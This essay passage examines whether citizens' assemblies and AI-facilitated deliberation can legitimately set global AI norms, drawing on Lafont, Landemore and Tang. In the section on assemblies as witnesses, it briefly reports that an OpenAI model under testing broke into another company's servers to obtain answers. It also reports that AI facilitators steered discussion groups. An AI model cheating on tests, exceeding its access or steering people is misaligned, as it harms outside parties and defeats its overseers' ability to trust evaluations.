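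### Online deliberation with AI facilitators

The online discussions would come much closer to what Lafont asks for. Participants would have to defend their proposals to people who might suffer from them, and could change their minds in response. Landemore treats Meta's 2022 forum on virtual reality as a preview and wants the company to repeat it at the scale of its AI assistant, which has about a billion monthly users.

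If anyone could join, the discussions would have the same advantage as Deliberation Day, which is that people who were absent would have chosen to stay away. In the symposium, the political theorist Daniela Cammack sees much the same advantage in the open assemblies of ancient Greece. Landemore objects to open meetings partly because they draw an unrepresentative crowd and partly because many people have no time for them. Meeting online removes the need to travel, but someone with two jobs may still not have a free evening.

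It is also unclear whether AI makes a good facilitator. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) reports two experiments in which 879 people, in groups of three, discussed how to divide real money between charities. AI facilitation did not significantly improve agreement, and participation remained as unequal as before, but people consistently preferred it. The AI also measurably steered the groups. Participants' approval is therefore poor evidence that a facilitator is neutral, and a company that relied on satisfaction surveys could miss the steering.

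The evidence for using AI to draft joint statements is better. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Habermas Machine, a system that researchers at Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts several possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predictions in a simulated ranked-choice election to find the drafts with the broadest support. The members rank those drafts and criticise the winner. The system then uses their criticisms to write new drafts, and the members vote again.

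Participants endorsed these statements more than ones written by human mediators, and the groups were less divided at the end than at the start. The first-round statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and the statements revised after the criticisms gave minorities more weight than that. AI synthesis therefore need not neglect minorities the way the ordinary summaries did. But the designers of such a system have to choose a voting rule, and with it how much a minority should count, which is a political decision. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue that because every synthesis of public opinion depends on such choices, people should use it to guide their thinking and never treat it as a binding decision.

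The Habermas Machine's users also wrote to the system instead of to one another. Unlike interviewees, they responded to a text that contained the others' views. They could also reject a draft that misrepresented them. Tessler and colleagues think the method could in principle work for very large groups, but warn that the opacity of language models can undermine the legitimacy of what the models produce.

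That opacity matters more as the numbers grow. If 100 million people deliberated in groups of ten, each person would exchange reasons with nine others and learn what everyone else thought from an AI's synthesis. If the synthesis left out an argument that had persuaded her whole group, she might never find out whether other groups had answered it or the model had dropped it. Publishing the groups' discussions would let journalists and researchers check which had happened, and a final vote would let participants reject a text that they didn't think reflected their discussions.

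### Citizens' assemblies and referendums

Landemore leaves voting to the last stage of her plan, when the results of national assemblies and referendums would go to the global citizens' assembly, which could then amend or replace the text. A small group chosen by lot would therefore have the last word on a document that hundreds of millions of people had helped to write. Lafont objects to this kind of shortcut, and it is also hard to reconcile with Landemore's own view that referendums must authorise the system.

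She could avoid the difficulty by holding the assembly before the vote. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly recommended liberalising abortion law, and about two-thirds of voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. Citizens outside the assembly could consider its reasons before anything took effect and could reject its recommendation, as voters in British Columbia did when an assembly there proposed a new electoral system.

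## Do the arguments hold for AI norms meant for the whole world?

Ireland's assembly could leave the final decision to voters because Ireland has an electorate, a parliament that can call a referendum and courts that can hear complaints about it. There are no equivalent institutions for a norm meant for the whole world. No election includes everyone on Earth. In the UN General Assembly each government has one vote, whether or not its people elected it, and most of what the Assembly passes is only a recommendation. The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states, so an individual who thinks a global norm violates her rights cannot bring a case there.

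Public debate is also weaker across borders. Lafont, following Habermas, thinks of deliberation as a process that goes on for years in parliaments, newspapers and everyday conversation, and gradually changes what a whole political community takes for granted. Even people who never speak in public take part passively. But people in Lagos and Lima may use the same chatbot without following the same news or hearing each other's arguments about it, and most might never learn what a global assembly had concluded in their name. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers should worry less about random selection and deliberation and more about enduring publics and how AI might reshape them. This criticism is stronger at the global level, because organisers could recruit a sample within months but could not create a public for it to talk to.

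The missing institutions also help the case for global minipublics. Within a state, an empowered minipublic takes decisions away from a parliament that voters can replace. Landemore describes the global alternative as a few AI companies and a couple of governments deciding for everyone else. A farmer in Kenya has no vote on how an American company trains its models, so an assembly that took over the decision would not take away any power she has. She already defers blindly in Lafont's sense, and she has more reason to expect that an informed sample of humanity would agree with her than that a board of directors would.

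A global assembly avoids displacing elected legislatures only on norms that no elected body has taken up. The European Union and Colorado both have laws on AI, and if the assembly's conclusions overrode such laws, it would displace elected legislatures. Being a better guide than a company's boardroom also doesn't give an assembly the authority to bind anyone.

Scale is another problem. In a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Audrey Tang, the country's first digital minister, told OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba that even a global sample of 10,000 would leave most people uninvited. Each person would have roughly one chance in 800,000 of a seat. Tang proposed adding local venues where everyone else could take part and contribute knowledge to the assembly.

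### Lafont on democracy beyond the state

Mark Warren, a democratic theorist, criticised *Democracy without Shortcuts* for concentrating on the state. In 2020 Lafont agreed that it did but called the focus contingent, meaning nothing in her theory requires it. She had spent a decade criticising state-centred theories in her work on global institutions and human rights. She returned to the state because she feared democracy was eroding even in rich countries where she had taken it for granted.

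Warren also suggested replacing the all-subjected principle, that everyone bound by a rule should have a say in making it, with the all-affected principle. Under that principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should be taken into account or have a say. This is attractive when harm crosses borders, because the people who suffer it may not be subject to any law made by those who cause it. Lafont thinks we need both principles, for different purposes. In her view, justice requires us to regulate our dealings with everyone we cannot avoid affecting, and democracy then requires that everyone subject to those regulations can see themselves as their authors.

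Lafont warns against using the all-affected principle to decide who is left out. If only the people directly affected had a say, foreigners could not legitimately oppose a country's laws that imprison gay people or allow the stoning of women for adultery. She thinks human rights violations are everyone's concern. Leaving such matters to the parties most directly involved would also abandon the weaker party to the stronger one.

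Lafont does not discuss AI in this reply, so applying it to AI is an inference. Suppose an international rule limited how fast companies could develop their most powerful models. It would directly bind only a few companies, and a very literal reading of the all-subjected principle would let them write it themselves. That would be absurd under the all-affected principle, since everyone else would live with the risks of going too fast and the downsides of going too slowly. Similarly, a rule about imitating voices restricts the users of a chatbot, but the people whose voices they want to copy may never have used one. A company that consulted only its users would leave out the people the rule is meant to protect.

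Lafont concludes that global justice requires a defence of global participatory democracy, but she calls this "a task for another book". Her theory therefore does not support the view that blind deference becomes acceptable when a decision applies across borders. However, the 2020 reply does not describe the institutions that would let eight billion people avoid such deference.

### Her three accepted uses, applied to an AI norm

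The uses of minipublics that Lafont accepts within a state depend on organised groups that already campaign on an issue and can bring a minipublic's conclusions to the public. Such groups also exist internationally, but they would often have to take a global minipublic's conclusions back to national institutions.

A global minipublic used for contestation might reject something most people currently accept, such as employers using AI to read workers' emotions through a camera. Trade unions could then publicise its reasons, press parliaments to reconsider and cite the result in national courts.

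Vigilant use suits cases where companies have written norms against the wishes of an informed public. If a company let its chatbots go beyond the friendly companionship that most participants in Meta's 2023 forum preferred, campaigners could cite that result against it. They could then demand a law or a ballot initiative within a state, but they might have little more than bad publicity to use against a company based abroad.

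The anticipatory use seems to suit global AI norms best, because it does not need an existing global debate. Few people have an opinion on how far AI systems should be allowed to train their successors, and a few companies largely make the decisions in private, much as governments negotiate trade agreements. An assembly could identify the most important decisions and explain them so that newspapers and parliaments could take them up. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* goes further and suggests that an assembly could help set limits, in advance, on what officials may do in an emergency. Under Lafont's argument, a legislature and the public would have to debate those limits before they took effect.

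### An assembly as a witness between rivals

Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, called for a global assembly alongside local ones. In September 2026 Landemore and Tang gave it a more specific purpose. On 12 September Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement of AI models and promised independent evaluators continuing access to his company's systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise within hours. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argue that this agreement cannot end the race by itself, because the companies fear one another, as do the American and Chinese governments.

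They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a problem in game theory that comes from Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. The stag is a shared slowdown that leaves time to make AI safe, and the hare is the lead that one company or country could gain by racing ahead. Suppose, for illustration, that a share of the stag is worth 10, a hare is worth 4 and waiting for a stag that escapes is worth nothing. A hunter should then stay if she thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that all the others will. She doesn't have to be forced to stay, but she needs a reason to be that confident in the others.

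Landemore and Tang argue that confidence requires verification and a witness that every side finds credible. Evaluators can do some of the verification, but they won't reassure a rival enough if the AI companies hire them and set the risk thresholds. As the witness, Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

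There is reason to want outsiders involved. In *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, Tang (2026) recalls that an OpenAI model being tested broke into another company's servers to find the answers. OpenAI admitted in its report that there had been earlier cheating, which came to light only after an outside company was harmed.

It is less clear that an assembly could do the job. Ordinary citizens cannot tell by inspecting a data centre whether a company is secretly training a stronger model, so they would have to rely on evaluators. A government that distrusted the evaluators would have little reason to trust an assembly that repeated their findings. The selection of members would also be contentious. Among 1,000 people chosen in proportion to population, about 170 would be Chinese and about 40 American. The US government might object to those numbers and doubt that the Chinese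 members could speak freely.

The argument also depends on what the rivals want. If a government values a lead at 12 and a shared slowdown at 10, it is no longer in a stag hunt, and proof that its rival had slowed down would give it a reason to speed up. Landemore and Tang reply in effect that a lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. That would persuade only a government that takes the danger as seriously as they do, though an assembly might help to change a sceptical government's mind.

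A witness that only reports whether companies keep their promises does not require blind deference from the public. Setting the pace, as the essay's title suggests the people should do, is a different job, because a slower pace could reduce the risk of disaster but also delay a treatment that somebody needs. SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026) gives Tang's view that translation and other safe uses should keep accelerating, while computing power should move away from forms of AI that nobody understands. Somebody would have to decide which systems belong in each group, and if an assembly did so, the people who lost out could fairly ask who gave it that right.

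### Binding like the Universal Declaration

Landemore more modestly claims that the global AI constitution produced by her three-stage consultation would bind in the way the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. No court would enforce it, but governments and campaigners would cite it, and those who ignored it would damage their reputations. She admits that many countries violate the Declaration daily, but thinks a shared norm that grows stronger over decades is better than none.

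Lafont's argument starts from the claim that laws coerce people, so it seems not to apply to a text that no one enforces. The history of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights supports this reply to her. The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration in 1948 without making it legally binding, then in 1966 adopted two treaties that turned much of it into law for the states that ratified them. An AI constitution could develop in the same way, with parliaments debating each part before it became enforceable. Minipublics would then have a role very close to the one Lafont gives them within a single country.

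But Landemore also wants governments to be penalized for refusing. A government that stayed out could lose access to joint safety research and to preferential arrangements for chips and computing power. Some of the harm would fall on people in that country, even if they had never heard of the constitution. A text with such penalties attached is no longer simply advice, even though the penalties are milder than a criminal law and countries already use trade to put pressure on one another.

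AI companies could also put the text into effect without any government. The Universal Declaration needs states to carry it out, but a company can train a model to follow a constitution and release that model to a billion people. A user would encounter the norm when the chatbot refused a request. She could switch to another chatbot, unless all the large companies had adopted the same text. No law would coerce her, but she would live under a rule she had no part in making and could not challenge in court.

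Lafont also worries about decisions that formally remain with voters. She imagines a recommendation that 65 per cent of voters would support on its merits, but that passes with 80 per cent because voters with no opinion back it on the strength of a minipublic's endorsement. Opponents face what looks like overwhelming public support, although many of those voters never considered the question. A document presented as the will of humanity could put its critics in every country in the same position. Soft authority therefore avoids the strongest form of Lafont's objection only as long as people remain free to reject the text and its sponsors are honest about how many people supported it, and where.

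### A majority of the world and a minority bloc

The earlier example of a sample that splits 65 to 35 can be extended to the world, again with a simple calculation of the author's own, not one made by Lafont, Fishkin or Landemore. Suppose one bloc of countries has 80 per cent of the world's population, and 75 per cent of its people would support an AI norm after deliberating. The other bloc has the remaining 20 per cent, and only 25 per cent of its people would support the norm. Supporters in the first bloc make up 60 per cent of humanity and those in the second make up 5 per cent, so the total is again 65 per cent.

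Someone in the smaller bloc is like the member of the religious minority in the earlier example, and has only a 25 per cent chance of agreeing with the result. If she knows this, she has good reason to expect to disagree, so her problem is no longer blindness. Publishing the results by region, as Landemore proposes, would let her learn this but would not give her a reason to accept the norm.

If each bloc decided for itself, the larger would adopt the norm and the smaller would reject it. Three-quarters of the people in each would get their way, which is 75 per cent of humanity instead of 65. This is a good reason to let countries or regions decide some norms, such as how far a chatbot should adapt to local customs. It doesn't apply to the pace of frontier AI, where one bloc's decision could endanger the other.

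For norms that must be global, the organisers could require a majority in both blocs. But then the opponents in the smaller bloc, who are 15 per cent of humanity, could block what 65 per cent want. Such a veto is easier to defend if the norm would take away a basic freedom than if it would stop a company from endangering everyone. Someone would also have to draw the boundaries of the blocs, and a country outvoted within its own bloc could make the same complaint.

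### Companies as conveners

Landemore thinks the heads of AI companies may be better placed than heads of government to start a global deliberation, because no public body can reach so many people so quickly. The companies' record suggests they can consult the public when they choose to. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. In some areas that model was less biased than one trained on the company's own principles. But a small internal team wrote the new constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026, with input from the model and a few outside experts. OpenAI funded ten teams in 2023 to develop ways of collecting public input. Landemore, who advised that programme, says it never came close to what the company's reach could support.

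A company that organises a forum usually chooses the questions. It can ask how a chatbot should remember conversations without asking whether the chatbot should be released at all, or how much of the company's profit should go to safety. Participants can deliberate well on the questions they receive and still have no influence over the ones that matter most to them. Landemore's questions are much broader and include who should govern AI and by what principles, which a company has an obvious interest in.

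The company can also ignore the result. A government that ignores a citizens' assembly may have to defend itself at the next election, but users cannot vote out a chief executive. They can stop using the product, but that is a weaker threat when there are few alternatives or their employer has chosen it.

Accountability would have to start before deliberation began. An independent body would need to control the questions, briefing materials and choice of experts, and the company would have to state which decisions the results could affect. Afterwards, the company would respond publicly to each recommendation by a fixed date and give reasons for any it rejected. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that assemblies could review whether institutions had acted legitimately, and a second panel could review the company's response in this way. A public authority would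 still need the power to penalise broken promises.

The United States has so far relied on something much weaker. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the "morally binding" commitment that AI executives signed at the White House on 29 September leaves audits to the companies' own boards. It names no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions.

A promise to adopt whatever a forum recommended would create the opposite problem by turning the forum into an empowered minipublic. A duty to respond publicly is weaker, but it would let other people judge both the recommendations and the company's reasons for rejecting them.

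### The UN dialogue and the Citizens' Track

Landemore wants the United Nations to convene the final global assembly, so that companies do not end up owning a process they started. The UN already has a forum on AI, but its members are governments. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes the first round of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which began in September 2025 and ended with a two-day session in Geneva in July 2026. Civil society groups, academics and companies could take part alongside governments. Protecting children was a recurring theme in the 18-page summary that the two chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published on 8 September.

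The second session will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings on the main priorities. The Center points out that including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also makes it harder to agree on anything substantial. Formal equality between governments also differs from equality between people, since citizens of an undemocratic state may have had no say in what their delegate supports. Meanwhile, António Guterres is stepping down as UN Secretary-General after a decade, and *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of his successor as critical.

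The Citizens' Track on AI campaign aims to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation part of international AI governance. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Global Citizens' Assembly. The campaign launched a white paper in July 2026, around the time of the Geneva session, and published recommendations for the next Dialogue at the end of that month. In September it was holding workshops, online and in the United States, to design a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies.

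The executive summary of the campaign's report, which appears in the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, warns that AI governance will lack legitimacy and risk a public backlash unless the people affected help to shape it. These are separate dangers, because a well-advertised consultation could prevent a backlash without giving anyone real influence. The campaign's plan to connect local deliberation with global forums is a more promising way to give people that influence.

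Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) set out a similar option two years earlier. Partners in different countries would hold local dialogues within a common framework and press for changes at home, and a global report would combine the findings. Connected by Data, now the campaign's interim secretariat, also considered a body that would commission work from existing assemblies. For example, it could ask a standing climate assembly to examine the environmental effects of AI.

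Local assemblies of this kind could begin to provide the public debate that a global minipublic lacks. People could discuss the global minipublic's conclusions in their own language, compare them with their own conclusions, and take their objections to institutions that are accountable to them. They would still need governments to listen. The campaign's next chance to win citizens a formal place in the UN process is the New York session in May.
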